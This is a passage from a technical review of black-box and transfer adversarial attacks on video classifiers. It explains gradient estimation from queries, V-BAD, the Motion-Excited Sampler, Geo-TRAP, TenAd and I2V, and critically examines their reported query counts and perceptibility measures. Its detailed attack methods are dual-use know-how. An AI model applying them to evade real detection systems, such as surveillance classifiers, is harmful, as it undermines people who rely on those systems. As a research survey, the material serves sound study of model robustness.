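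Cao and colleagues measured visibility with SSIM, PSNR and FID, a score that compares the features of two sets of images, and averaged each over the frames. They consider such measures unfair to an attack that changes the style on purpose. The measures also don't test whether the result is steady over time. The temporal loss applies only to the restyling, so the noise in the last stage can change freely from frame to frame. Cao and colleagues argue that this noise does little harm to consistency over time, citing SSIM values above 0.76 between the restyled and final videos, but averages over separate frames can't show this. Their better evidence is that a detector based on optical flow mostly failed to detect the attacked videos.

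A group of 160 people recruited online also judged the videos. In one test, they rated attacked videos as natural in 51% of responses and clean videos as natural in 57%. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), though this doesn't prove that viewers saw no difference. The low figure for clean videos also suggests that many participants found the clips unnatural for reasons other than the attack, which would make any further loss of quality harder to detect.

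In the second test, participants judged which videos were real. For pairs with one clean and one attacked video, 32% of the answers were right about both videos and 31% were wrong about both. In another 25%, participants judged both to be real, in 4% they judged both to be fake, and in 8% they were undecided. Leaving out the undecided answers, participants judged 62% of the clean videos and 61% of the attacked ones to be real, so they couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

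This is a sensible test for videos uploaded to a platform, because viewers normally never see the original. But an operator who watches the same room every day might notice that its colours have changed. Longer videos are also harder to restyle. Cao and colleagues used 16-frame clips, which last less than a second, and they expect choosing a style to become harder when the scene changes.

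## How does an attacker who can only query the model search so many values?

StyleFool and the heuristic attack both use queries to decide how to change a video. If the system returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the video slightly and measuring how the scores change. According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), attacks that use scores are generally stronger and harder to defend against than those that use only the label.

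### Estimating a gradient from scores

Estimating one gradient for C3D's clip by changing one value at a time takes about 600,000 queries. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, describe a version that moves each value up and then down, which doubles the number of queries.

Many attacks therefore try random directions. A direction is an array of random numbers with the same shape as the video, so adding a little of it changes every value at once. Suppose the score for "playing violin" is 0.910. One random pattern lowers it to 0.907, and another raises it to 0.911. The attacker adds three parts of the first pattern to the estimate and subtracts one part of the second. For q directions u₁ to u_q and a small step σ, the estimate is:

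$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i$$

A direction close to the gradient's raises the loss L and gets a large weight in the average. The rest of each direction is random and tends to cancel out as the attacker averages over more directions. A common variant, natural evolution strategies (NES), tests each direction together with its opposite.

### Why more values make the estimate worse

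When there are many values, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient, so testing it reveals very little. Cheng and colleagues prove a general formula for the error of the estimate. If the directions favour no value over any other, the formula implies that q of them recover this share of the gradient's squared length:

$$\frac{q}{D+q-1}$$

D is the number of values. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is roughly the square root of the share. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The table gives the share and the cosine similarity for 50 random directions.

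| What the attacker searches | Values | Share recovered | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour offset per frame, 16 frames | 48 | 52% | 0.72 |
| One 224×224 image | 150,528 | 0.033% | 0.018 |
| C3D's clip | 602,112 | 0.0083% | 0.009 |
| I3D's 64-frame clip | 9,633,792 | 0.0005% | 0.002 |

An attacker needs almost as many directions as there are values to recover half of the squared gradient, but an attack can make progress with far fewer. At a similarity of 0.009, a gradient-sign step raises the loss by roughly 1% as much as it would with white-box access. Over many steps, these gains add up and the random errors partly cancel.

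Searching fewer values seems the natural remedy, but it doesn't help by itself. Suppose the attacker draws directions from a subspace with M free values, and this subspace contains a share s of the squared gradient. The same formula then gives a recovered share of:

$$s\cdot\frac{q}{M+q-1}$$

A random subspace with M of the D dimensions contains about M/D of the squared gradient, which cancels the benefit of searching fewer dimensions. For example, a pattern repeated in all 16 frames of C3D's clip has 37,632 free values, a sixteenth of the total. If it also contains only a sixteenth of the squared gradient, 50 directions within it recover 0.0083% of the squared gradient, the same as without the restriction. Restricting the search saves queries only if the subspace contains more than M/D of the squared gradient, so the attacker has to guess something about where the gradient points.

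### V-BAD: correcting an image model's guess

V-BAD, which Jiang, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, takes this guess from networks trained on still images. At each step, it passes every frame through three such networks and computes which pixel changes would push the frame's features towards those of random noise or, in a targeted attack, those of a video from the target class. It keeps only the signs of these changes, so the tentative perturbation is +1 or −1 everywhere.

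V-BAD then divides each frame into an 8×8 grid of patches and searches for one weight per patch. For a 32-frame clip at 224×224 pixels, this means finding 2,048 weights instead of 4.8 million values. NES estimates the weights with 48 queries, using 24 random sets of weights and their opposites. V-BAD multiplies each patch by its weight, takes a gradient-sign step, and clips the result to the budget. Because the step uses only signs, the sign of each weight determines whether its patch receives the image networks' pattern or the exact opposite.

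V-BAD reads only the top label and its score, so a targeted attack must start from a video of the target class and keep that class as the top label while it gradually reduces the permitted difference from the original video.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues attacked one correctly classified video per class. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 13 brightness levels), with a limit of 300,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, with success rates in brackets. The recurrent network is an image network with an LSTM.

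| Dataset | I3D, untargeted | I3D, targeted | Recurrent, untargeted | Recurrent, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 3,642 (100%) | 60,687 (98%) | 784 (100%) | 84,294 (93%) |
| HMDB-51 | 1,152 (100%) | 34,260 (97%) | 197 (100%) | 44,944 (98%) |
| Kinetics-400 | 1,012 (100%) | 54,528 (100%) | 293 (100%) | 70,897 (97%) |

An average of 197 queries is only about four steps. Patterns from image networks probably work so well here because the recurrent network contains an image network.

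Before the correction, the tentative perturbation had a similarity of −0.0003 to the true gradient, so it was useless as a whole, but its individual patches could still be useful. If half the patches point slightly the right way and half slightly the wrong way, their similarities cancel, and the weights can then reverse the wrong ones. The correction raised the similarity to 0.0047, while a version that estimated every value separately reached only 0.0030 with twice as many queries per step. Assuming a 32-frame I3D clip, the formula predicts 0.0032 for that version, so it did about as well as random directions can. On the same assumption, V-BAD's patches captured roughly four times as much of the squared gradient as a random subspace of the same size would.

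A test on 20 classes of UCF-101 suggests that the local arrangement of the pattern matters. V-BAD needed 49,797 queries on average with patches of neighbouring pixels and 77,881 with random groups of values. Replacing the image networks' pattern with random signs raised the average to 107,499. Setting every sign to +1 took 51,786 queries but fooled the network on only 70% of the videos. None of these versions uses relationships between frames, because V-BAD computes the pattern and patches separately for each frame.

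### The Motion-Excited Sampler: noise shaped by movement

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Motion-Excited Sampler*, argue that an attack on video should use the video's movement. Codecs store motion vectors, which record where each 16×16 block of pixels came from. The researchers trace these vectors back over 12 frames to make a motion map. Optical flow can also produce such a map, but the attack usually needed more queries with it.

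The attack uses the map to look up values in an array of random noise. If the map gives a pixel's movement as (4, 5), the pixel receives the noise value at position (4, 5). Pixels with the same movement get the same value, so the noise forms blocks. The number of free values depends on how many different movements the map contains. A 224×224 frame has 196 blocks of 16×16 pixels, so there may be only a few hundred free values per frame. However, the attack picks each frame's map at random from the whole set and picks again every ten steps, so a frame's noise may follow movement from another part of the video.

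The attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient, which starts at zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw random noise and rearrange it with the motion maps to get a direction.
2. Add a little of this direction to the running estimate, and subtract the same amount from it, to get two candidates. Query the model once with each candidate added to the video.
3. Move the running estimate towards the candidate that did more to lower the model's confidence in the correct label.
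4. Take a gradient-sign step with the new estimate and clip the result to the budget.
5. Query the model again to check whether the label has changed.

Each round uses three queries. In untargeted attacks, the step size is 0.025 and the perturbation limit is 0.03 (about 8 levels), so two steps in the same direction take a value to its limit. After that, the attack is mostly a search for which values to raise and which to lower.

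Zhang and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on I3D and TSN, with one video per class and a limit of 60,000 queries.

| Dataset | I3D: V-BAD | I3D: Motion-Excited Sampler | TSN: V-BAD | TSN: Motion-Excited Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something | 7,239 | 592 | 495 | 244 |
| HMDB-51 | 5,064 | 3,915 | 2,405 | 831 |
| Kinetics-400 | 4,047 | 2,717 | 2,623 | 1,715 |
| UCF-101 | 8,819 | 4,748 | 17,638 | 5,353 |

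Success rates were at least 97%, except for V-BAD on TSN and UCF-101, where it was 91%. V-BAD's 8,819 queries on I3D and UCF-101 are more than twice the 3,642 reported in its own paper. The perturbation budget was smaller here, and Zhang and colleagues count every failed attack as 60,000 queries, whereas Jiang, Ma and colleagues leave failures out. In targeted attacks on Something-Something with a budget of 0.05, the Motion-Excited Sampler needed fewer than 25,000 queries on each network, while V-BAD needed 71,791 on I3D and 52,182 on TSN.

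On I3D and a subset of UCF-101, the attack took 15,798 queries with noise drawn independently for each frame and 6,876 with noise shaped by the motion maps. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replaced the maps' values with random numbers or a regular sequence wherever there was movement, which raised the count to 13,773 and 11,471 respectively. They conclude that the pattern of movement is the key factor. But both replacements also break up the blocks, so the advantage might come from using coarser noise rather than from following the movement.

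The results on TSN favour coarser noise as the explanation. TSN ignores the order of the frames, so an attack can't fool it by disrupting motion. Yet the maps saved more on TSN than on I3D, with 72% against 56% on UCF-101 and 84% against 73% on Kinetics-400.

The choice of loss made about as much difference as the maps. On I3D and UCF-101, the attack took 17,362 queries with cross-entropy and succeeded on 80% of the videos. With the loss Zhang and colleagues preferred, the gap between the two highest class scores before the softmax, it took 6,876 queries and succeeded on every video.

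### Geo-TRAP: one frame of noise, zoomed and shifted

Li, Aich and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, object that the movement in a clean video needn't match the way an effective perturbation changes over time. Their attack, Geo-TRAP, uses the same loop with a different kind of direction. It draws one frame of random noise, and a random zoom factor, horizontal shift and vertical shift for each frame of the clip. Each frame of the direction is the same noise, zoomed and shifted by that frame's values.

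For C3D's clip, this means drawing 37,632 values for the noise and 48 for the transformations, 37,680 in all. Geo-TRAP draws each frame's transformation independently, so the noise doesn't move smoothly across the clip. It may be large in one frame and small or partly out of view in the next.

Li, Aich and colleagues tested the attack on 16-frame clips with a budget of 10 levels. They used one video per class from UCF-101 and four per class from Jester. Besides C3D, SlowFast and I3D, they attacked TPN, a network that combines features at several tempos. The untargeted attacks in the table had a limit of 60,000 queries, and the averages include failed attacks.

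| Network | Jester: Motion-Excited Sampler | Jester: Geo-TRAP | UCF-101: Motion-Excited Sampler | UCF-101: Geo-TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 4,549 (99%) | 1,602 (100%) | 14,336 (82%) | 11,490 (86%) |
| SlowFast | 1,906 (100%) | 521 (100%) | 4,673 (97%) | 1,547 (99%) |
| TPN | 6,269 (91%) | 3,315 (92%) | 20,369 (76%) | 17,716 (76%) |
| I3D | 3,029 (99%) | 1,599 (100%) | 7,400 (94%) | 4,887 (97%) |

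Li, Aich and colleagues report that in untargeted attacks on Jester, Geo-TRAP used 64.78% fewer queries than the Motion-Excited Sampler against C3D, 72.66% fewer against SlowFast and 47.21% fewer against I3D. The reductions were smaller on UCF-101, at about 20%, 67% and 34%. Against a fourth model, TPN, Geo-TRAP used 47% fewer queries on Jester and 13% fewer on UCF-101.

If each failed attack on C3D with UCF-101 videos used the full 60,000 queries, failures account for more than 70% of the average query count for both Geo-TRAP and the Motion-Excited Sampler. On that assumption, successful attacks averaged about 3,700 queries with Geo-TRAP and 4,000 with the Motion-Excited Sampler, so most of Geo-TRAP's 20% saving comes from failing less often.

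In targeted attacks, with a limit of 200,000 queries, Geo-TRAP cut the average number of queries on C3D and Jester from 26,704 to 6,198. On C3D and UCF-101, it needed 71,820 queries instead of 100,467 and raised the success rate from 71% to 86%. The advantage held when Li, Aich and colleagues repeated one targeted test on I3D and Jester five times. Geo-TRAP needed between 5,758 and 11,782 queries, while the Motion-Excited Sampler needed between 20,290 and 25,312.

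The perturbation budget affects the number of queries even more than the choice of attack does. For C3D on Jester, doubling the budget from 8 to 16 levels cut the queries Geo-TRAP used in untargeted attacks from 2,614 to 311. Query counts from papers with different budgets are therefore a poor basis for comparing attacks.

### Is it the structure in time or the smaller search?

Li, Aich and colleagues say Geo-TRAP succeeds because it searches fewer values and because its noise has a structure in time that may disrupt the motion in the video. They also measured how similar each attack's first gradient estimate was to the true gradient, averaged over 1,000 videos. Their supplement lists the results for four losses, and the table gives the ranges in thousandths.

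| Noise | Jester | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every frame | 0.88–1.02 | 0.92–1.06 |
| One frame, repeated | 0.83–1.06 | 0.68–0.85 |
| Motion-Excited Sampler | 1.04–1.42 | 1.42–1.80 |
| Geo-TRAP | 1.38–2.00 | 2.21–2.57 |

For an input of C3D's size, one random direction has an average similarity of 1.03 thousandths, which is close to the first row. Repeating one frame of noise across a 16-frame clip makes the search space 16 times smaller, yet the estimates were no better on Jester and worse on UCF-101. This is good evidence that a smaller search space alone doesn't explain the gain. The evidence from complete attacks is more mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, repeated noise needed fewer queries than independent noise in three of four cases, but far more than noise shaped by motion maps.

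The comparison of transformations points the same way. These are the average queries for untargeted attacks on Jester:

| Transformation | Numbers per frame | C3D | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom only | 1 | 1,407 | 325 | 3,574 | 1,239 |
| Shift only | 2 | 3,340 | 1,316 | 5,305 | 3,943 |
| Zoom and shift (Geo-TRAP's default) | 3 | 1,602 | 521 | 3,315 | 1,599 |
| Zoom, shift and rotation | 4 | 1,621 | 532 | 3,746 | 1,629 |
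| Any affine transformation, which can also stretch and skew | 6 | 2,716 | 1,057 | 4,579 | 2,679 |

Shifting took 1.5 to 4 times as many queries as zooming, but on C3D's clip the number of values to search ranges only from 37,648 to 37,728 across the transformations, a difference of 0.2%. The kind of transformation must therefore matter more than the number of values. Li, Aich and colleagues instead suggest that the more flexible transformations do worse because they enlarge the search space unnecessarily. Zooming beat shifting in all 12 of their tests and beat the default in nine. Those tests also included targeted attacks on Jester and untargeted attacks on UCF-101.

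Zooming changes the noise within each frame as well as from frame to frame. Enlarged noise is coarser, so neighbouring pixels change together, and shrunken noise covers only part of the frame. Either effect could help in an attack on a single image. V-BAD's patches and the Motion-Excited Sampler's blocks also make neighbouring pixels change together, so this may be what the three attacks have in common. Li, Aich and colleagues didn't test a version that zooms every frame by the same amount, which they would have needed to isolate the effect of time.

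The results on the two datasets also give little support to the idea that Geo-TRAP works by disrupting motion. Its estimates improved more over independent noise on UCF-101 than on Jester, where the labels depend more on movement. Its savings over the Motion-Excited Sampler were larger on Jester, but both of those attacks vary their noise over time.

Structure in time may still help. Shifting alone doesn't make the noise coarser, yet it needed fewer queries than the Motion-Excited Sampler in nine of the 12 tests, and the three exceptions were all on I3D. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure in time, because a shift can also push some of the noise out of the frame. On the present evidence, the gain comes from better directions, which are probably better largely because of their pattern within each frame.

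### Query attacks since 2025

Ramesh Babu and colleagues note that query attacks on video still need many queries, despite efforts to search fewer values. Haghjooei and Rezghi claim to need fewer by searching only low-rank perturbations. According to its title, *FeatureFool* (2025) fools video models with no queries, which would remove the need to estimate gradients.

All three attacks in this section need scores. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023) points out that V-BAD and the Motion-Excited Sampler work poorly when the system returns only labels.

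The benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues includes both a gradient-estimation attack and Square Attack, which searches at random instead. At two or three queries per iteration, the benchmark's limit of 200 iterations would allow 400 to 600 queries, fewer than Geo-TRAP needed on average in seven of the eight untargeted tests above. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that a classifier can appear robust because an attack stopped too early, so one that withstands these attacks may still fail against longer ones.

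## Does a low-rank perturbation make the search cheaper?

TenAd, the attack by Haghjooei and Rezghi, searches for four short vectors and multiplies them to produce a perturbation for the whole clip. For C3D's input, the vectors contain 243 numbers in total. Haghjooei and Rezghi report that TenAd fooled C3D after about 22 queries per video, while three earlier attacks needed between 3,329 and 71,481. Searching so few numbers may well save queries, but there are good reasons to doubt that the saving is this large.

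### What rank means

Take a height vector (1, 2) and a width vector (3, 0, −1). Their outer product multiplies each number in one vector by each number in the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}3&0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&-1\\6&0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

This brightens the left column of a picture two pixels high and three pixels wide, leaves the middle column unchanged and darkens the right one. A time vector (1, −1) extends the change to two frames, with every sign reversed in frame 2. A colour vector (1, 0.5, 0) then applies the full change to red, half of it to green and none to blue. The green value of the top left pixel in frame 2 therefore changes by 1 × 3 × 0.5 × (−1) = −1.5.

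The rank of an array is the smallest number of such products that add up to it. The example needs only one, so it has rank 1. In a rank-1 perturbation, every row of a frame is a multiple of the same row, so the pattern is made of crossed horizontal and vertical bands. Even a short diagonal line needs more than one product.

In a rank-1 perturbation, every frame is a multiple of the same pattern. The pattern can grow stronger, fade or reverse sign over time, but it can't move. A dot that shifts one pixel to the right in each of 16 frames has rank 16.

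### Turning labels into distances

TenAd needs only the top label. A small change to a video usually leaves the label as it was, so one query rarely reveals whether the change helped. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, solved this problem for images with a method called Opt-attack. It measures how far the attacker has to go in a given direction θ before the label changes:

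$$g(\theta)=\min\Big\{\lambda>0:\ \text{label}\Big(x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big)\neq y\Big\}$$

Suppose the label is still "playing violin" at distances of 1, 2 and 3, but wrong at 4. The attacker tests 3.5 and keeps halving the interval that contains the change, so four queries locate it to within a sixteenth. If the distance is 3.62 in one direction and 3.55 after a small random nudge to that direction, the nudge helped, because a smaller perturbation now changes the label. The attacker can therefore estimate how the distance depends on the direction, much as other attacks estimate a gradient from scores. Opt-attack averages the estimates from 20 nudges at each step.

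Each nudge takes several queries, because the attacker has to measure a new distance, and shortening the distance takes many steps. A query count for this kind of attack therefore means little without the distance reached. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Opt-attack reached an average L2 distance of 6.98 after 71,100 queries, 4.71 after 127,086 and 3.11 after 237,342. A white-box attack reached 1.94.

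Newer methods run the same search with fewer queries. *Sign-OPT* (2019) tests a small change in direction with a single query, by checking whether the label is already wrong at the old distance, and reports 5 to 10 times fewer queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) also uses information from surrogate models. Haghjooei and Rezghi mention Sign-OPT as an improvement but build TenAd on the older Opt-attack.

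### One vector for each axis

TenAd scales its four vectors to length 1 before multiplying them, so the distance λ equals the L2 norm of the perturbation. Each round then has four steps:

1. Measure the distance for the current vectors.
2. Nudge the width vector at random, leave the other three unchanged, and measure the distance again. The difference shows which way to change the width vector.
3. Do the same for height, colour and time, starting from the current vectors each time.
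4. Update all four vectors.

The starting vectors can come from the video itself. Tucker decomposition finds patterns along each axis of the video and orders them by how much they contribute to it. An attacker can start with the leading patterns to change broad features, or with later ones to change finer details. Haghjooei and Rezghi don't report how much this choice matters.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a low-rank search to need fewer steps. Cheng, Le and colleagues prove that, if the boundary between labels is smooth, the number of steps Opt-attack needs grows at most in proportion to the number of values it searches over. Going from 602,112 values to 243 lowers that limit by a factor of about 2,500, other things being equal. However, the limit applies to reaching a direction that small changes no longer improve. In a search restricted to rank 1, the distance to the boundary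 in that direction may be much longer than in a search of the whole clip.

How much longer depends on whether effective perturbations are close to low rank. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that adversarial perturbations are intrinsically low-rank, and that confining a black-box search to a low-rank subspace made it more efficient. This supports restricting the search to low-rank perturbations, but not necessarily to rank 1. Haghjooei and Rezghi say rank 1 was enough in their experience, but give no results for higher ranks.

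### Twenty-two queries

They tested untargeted attacks on C3D, with 16 frames sampled evenly from each video. The running times are presumably in minutes, the unit they used in an earlier paper.

| Attack | HMDB-51: queries | Success | Time | UCF-101: queries | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TenAd | 22.4 | 99.21% | 6.6 | 22.5 | 98.10% | 6.8 |
| Yan and colleagues | 3,329 | 96.33% | 4.7 | 4,474 | 86.90% | 7.1 |
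| Heuristic attack | 5,948 | 99.16% | 11.1 | 53,596 | 97.50% | 55.5 |
| V-BAD | 68,584 | 95.00% | 32.2 | 71,481 | 87.00% | 31.7 |

TenAd's running time doesn't fit its query count. On HMDB-51, it took 6.6 minutes per video for 22 queries, or about 18 seconds per query, while the other attacks took between 0.03 and 0.11 seconds per query. C3D does the same work for each query whichever attack sends it, and multiplying four short vectors takes almost no time. TenAd therefore probably sent C3D many more than 22 inputs per video, and the reported 22 may count something else, such as rounds or distance measurements. At the heuristic attack's speed, 6.6 minutes is enough time for about 3,550 queries.

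The method also makes 22 queries hard to believe, because one round needs five distances and would take 25 queries even at five queries per distance. If the count is right, most attacks ended before completing a round, and their success came mainly from the starting pattern. This is possible, since Xie and colleagues fooled C3D on 43% of UCF-101 videos with smooth noise whose settings they had chosen at random, but that rate is far below 98%. Trying random rank-1 patterns, each scaled up until the label changes, would show how much the search contributes.

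A fair test would run the same search with and without the low-rank restriction and count queries the same way both times. The closest available comparison uses results from Wei and colleagues, who ran Opt-attack on all the pixels of C3D's clips while testing their heuristic attack. It took a median of 17,998 queries on UCF-101 and 14,510 on HMDB-51, with average changes of 4.3 and 2.9 brightness levels. TenAd's average changes appear to be 4.3 and 4.6 levels. On these figures, TenAd matched the full search's average change on UCF-101 with about one eight-hundredth of the queries, but needed a larger change on HMDB-51. However, these were separate experiments, and TenAd's query count is still in doubt.

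Haghjooei and Rezghi also leave their own previous attack, *QEBB* (2024), out of the table. QEBB sorts the 16 frames into five groups of similar frames without querying the model, and attacks the most typical frames of each group. It needed about 350 queries per video and fooled C3D every time on both datasets. TenAd used about 16 times fewer queries and had a slightly lower success rate. QEBB took 1.8 seconds per query, so its query count may have the same problem.

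The rows for the other three attacks match those in *QEBB* on queries, times and average changes. But four of the success rates are lower in the newer paper, which does not explain why. In *QEBB*, the heuristic attack succeeded on every video in both datasets, and the attack by Yan and colleagues did so on HMDB-51. If the newer paper had used those figures, TenAd would not have had the highest success rate on either dataset.

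Success rates are also hard to compare when the attacks have different limits. Haghjooei and Rezghi state no cap on the size of TenAd's perturbation, and an attack without a cap should rarely fail. Yan and colleagues capped the change in each frame at 5% of the pixel range and limited the number of queries.

Haghjooei and Rezghi experimented only on C3D and don't state how many videos they attacked. They leave Geo-TRAP out of the comparison, although Li, Aich and colleagues had tested it on C3D and UCF-101 four years earlier. Geo-TRAP's need for scores doesn't explain the omission, because the three attacks in the table need them too.

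There seems to be no independent test that could settle these questions. In June 2025, the dblp bibliography listed Haghjooei and Rezghi's paper only as a preprint. The paper has no link to code, and one figure is replaced by a note saying it will be added "After Final Review". TenAd isn't among the 14 attacks in the benchmark that Plinskiy and colleagues published in October 2026.

### Did earlier attacks ignore the axes?

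Geo-TRAP zooms and shifts its noise differently in each frame, which contradicts Haghjooei and Rezghi's claim that earlier attacks treated video as a flat vector. The l2,1 norm and the flickering attack also contradict it. Haghjooei and Rezghi knew of the flickering attack before they wrote about TenAd, since they cite it in *QEBB*. Their claim is closer to the truth for the three attacks in their table, which use the time axis only to choose frames, if at all.

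Some attacks on images used low-rank methods before TenAd. For instance, *Tensor Train Decomposition for Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2023) uses a low-rank format in the optimiser that searches for the perturbation. TenAd adds a separate vector for every axis and forms the perturbation as their product.

TenAd's use of time is also more limited than Geo-TRAP's, since only the strength and sign of its pattern can vary between frames.

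### Does low rank make a perturbation hard to see?

Haghjooei and Rezghi call TenAd's perturbations imperceptible, but their measurements don't support this. On HMDB-51, they report a mean absolute perturbation of 73.41 for the whole video and 4.59 for the perturbed frames. TenAd perturbs every frame, so the two averages should be equal. The first is 16 times the second, and the clip has 16 frames, so the whole-video figure looks like a sum over frames. The UCF-101 figures, 68.64 and 4.29, have the same ratio. If so, the average change is between 4 and 5 brightness levels. If 73.41 were an average, the perturbation would change pixel values by more than a quarter of their range on average.

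The SSIM figures, which should be close to 1 for similar frames, follow the same pattern. They are 0.391 for the whole video and 0.024 for the perturbed frames on HMDB-51, and 0.420 and 0.026 on UCF-101. Even the whole-video figures are far below the averages of 0.91 to 0.96 in Plinskiy and colleagues' benchmark. If the whole-video figures are also sums, the average SSIM per frame would be only about 0.025, and the frames would barely resemble the originals.

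Such low SSIM values are hard to reconcile with an average change of 4 or 5 levels. V-BAD's SSIM on HMDB-51 is even lower, at 0.00008, although its average change is only 3.7 levels, which wouldn't normally make a frame unrecognisable. The most likely explanation is an error in the SSIM calculation, perhaps from comparing frames on different brightness scales. The SSIM ranking, which favours TenAd, is therefore also weak evidence.

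Haghjooei and Rezghi's example of adding 256 to every value may have a similar problem. If the software that saved the frames used 8-bit arithmetic, a value of 200 became 456 and wrapped back to 200, so saving removed the perturbation. This too is an inference, because the paper doesn't describe how they saved the frames.

The TenAd paper also treats low rank itself as evidence that its perturbations are subtle. It lists the rank of each attack's perturbations along each axis, which is the number of independent patterns they contain in that direction. On UCF-101, V-BAD's perturbations had rank 3 in colour, 13 in time, and 101 and 106 in the two directions within the frame, while TenAd's had rank 1 in all four.

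But rank doesn't measure size. Multiplying a perturbation by 100 leaves its rank unchanged, while adding noise too faint to see can raise the rank from 1 to the maximum. In the same comparison, Haghjooei and Rezghi count seven perturbed frames per UCF-101 clip for the attack by Yan and colleagues, but list its rank in time as 13. A perturbation confined to seven frames can't have a rank in time above 7, so rounding may have left tiny differences in the other frames that raised the rank.

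Low rank also does not prevent flicker. The alternating perturbation flickers but has rank 1, because it is the outer product of four vectors, scaled to 2/255. The height, width and colour vectors are all ones, and the time vector alternates between +1 and −1. A steady brightening of the same size also has rank 1.

Haghjooei and Rezghi reasonably object that a perturbed key frame can stand out from its unchanged neighbours when the video plays. TenAd perturbs every frame, but the strength of its pattern can still jump from one frame to the next, because the search minimises only the total size of the perturbation. Haghjooei and Rezghi judge the result from printed frames and averages, which can't show such jumps. Limiting the jumps would be simple, since the perturbation's variation over time depends only on the 16 numbers in the time vector. A penalty on differences between neighbouring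 numbers would work like the roughness penalty in the flickering attack, though it might increase the distance to a wrong label.

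## Do perturbations made on one model fool another?

Perturbations made on one model often fool another, provided both models learned from similar videos and the perturbation is fairly large. An attacker who can't query a system can therefore compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and submit the attacked video once. The attack is more likely to work if the perturbation exploits features that both models use rather than quirks of the surrogate. Many gradient steps can overfit the perturbation to the surrogate, so that it fools the surrogate nearly every time but fools other models less often than a perturbation made with fewer steps.

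### Why timing gets in the way

Video models used as surrogates have their own weaknesses in time as well as in space. Hwang and colleagues found that I3D was most vulnerable at frames 3, 7, 11 and so on, and SlowFast at frames 1, 5, 9 and so on. A perturbation tuned to one model's most vulnerable frames therefore misses the other's.

In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared which frames matter most to six networks: smaller and larger versions of SlowFast, TPN and a non-local network (I3D with extra layers that compare distant points in space and time). For each of 400 Kinetics clips, they ranked the frames by their importance to each network, for example by blanking one frame at a time and measuring how much the loss rose. The rankings had low Spearman correlations between networks (1 means identical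 orders and 0 means unrelated ones).

Low correlations are only indirect evidence of different timing. Neighbouring frames look alike, so tiny differences in importance can decide their ranks. A gradient-sign attack also changes every frame by up to the full budget, however important the frame is, so it can't overfit by concentrating its changes on the wrong frames. It's more likely to overfit in the pattern it adds to each frame. Li and colleagues' test on C3D supports this, since the perturbations for the same frame at positions 5 and 9 had a correlation of only 0.39.

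### Averaging over shifted clips

Temporal translation, the attack that Wei, Chen and colleagues propose, computes each gradient on several copies of the clip, each shifted in time by a different number of frames. It then shifts the gradients back into line and averages them:

$$g=\sum_{i=-S}^{S}w_i\,R_{-i}\Big(\nabla L\big(f(R_i(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big)$$

Here R_i shifts the clip by i frames, and frames that leave one end return at the other. S is the largest shift, and the weights w_i can be equal or favour small shifts. In Li and colleagues' cyclic training, the perturbation moves while the video stays fixed. Here the two move together, so each frame keeps its own perturbation but takes several positions in the clip. For instance, frame 7 of an I3D clip also contributes gradients from positions 6 and 8, where I3D gives it much less weight. With a largest shift of 3 frames, each step requires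 computing seven gradients instead of one.

The attack had an average success rate of 61.56% on Kinetics-400 and 48.60% on UCF-101 when the surrogate and target models came from the same group of six networks.

### Borrowing an image model

An image model has no timing to overfit. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, use one as the surrogate in an attack called I2V. The image model's labels are objects, not actions, so the attack can't simply raise the loss for the correct label. It disrupts the model's features instead. For each frame xₜ, it solves:

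$$\min_{\delta_t}\;\cos\big(\varphi(x_t+\delta_t),\,\varphi(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

φ stands for the features in one of the image model's middle layers. Their cosine similarity to the clean features starts near 1, and the attack pushes it towards 0. It treats each frame separately and then puts the frames back together as a video. A variant adds up the similarities from several image models, so that the perturbation has to disrupt all of them.

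The surrogates were AlexNet, ResNet-101, SqueezeNet and VGG-16, all trained on ImageNet. The targets were the same kinds of video network as for temporal translation. Although I2V used no video model to make its perturbations, its average success rate was 77.88% on Kinetics-400 and 65.68% on UCF-101, about 16 and 17 percentage points higher than temporal translation's.

Wei and colleagues explain this by the similarity between the features of image and video networks. The attack's success is more convincing evidence for this than their direct measurement of the similarity. That measurement is weak evidence because they picked the image layers that matched best and averaged the features over 400 videos before comparing them. Also, many features in these networks can't be negative, so their cosine similarity can't be negative either, even if they are unrelated.

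V-BAD's initial pattern from image networks had almost no similarity to the video model's gradient. I2V's result can be consistent with this, because that similarity describes only a small step from the clean video. I2V takes many steps, and by the end it may have damaged features that the video model needs, even if its first step did little.

### Making neighbouring frames differ

I2V has to compute a new perturbation for each video. Kim and colleagues make a universal one from still images. Their perturbation has 32 frames and repeats if the video is longer. To train it, they add different frames of the perturbation to the same picture x, which produces a "pseudo-video" of a motionless scene. For frame n of the perturbation, they minimise:

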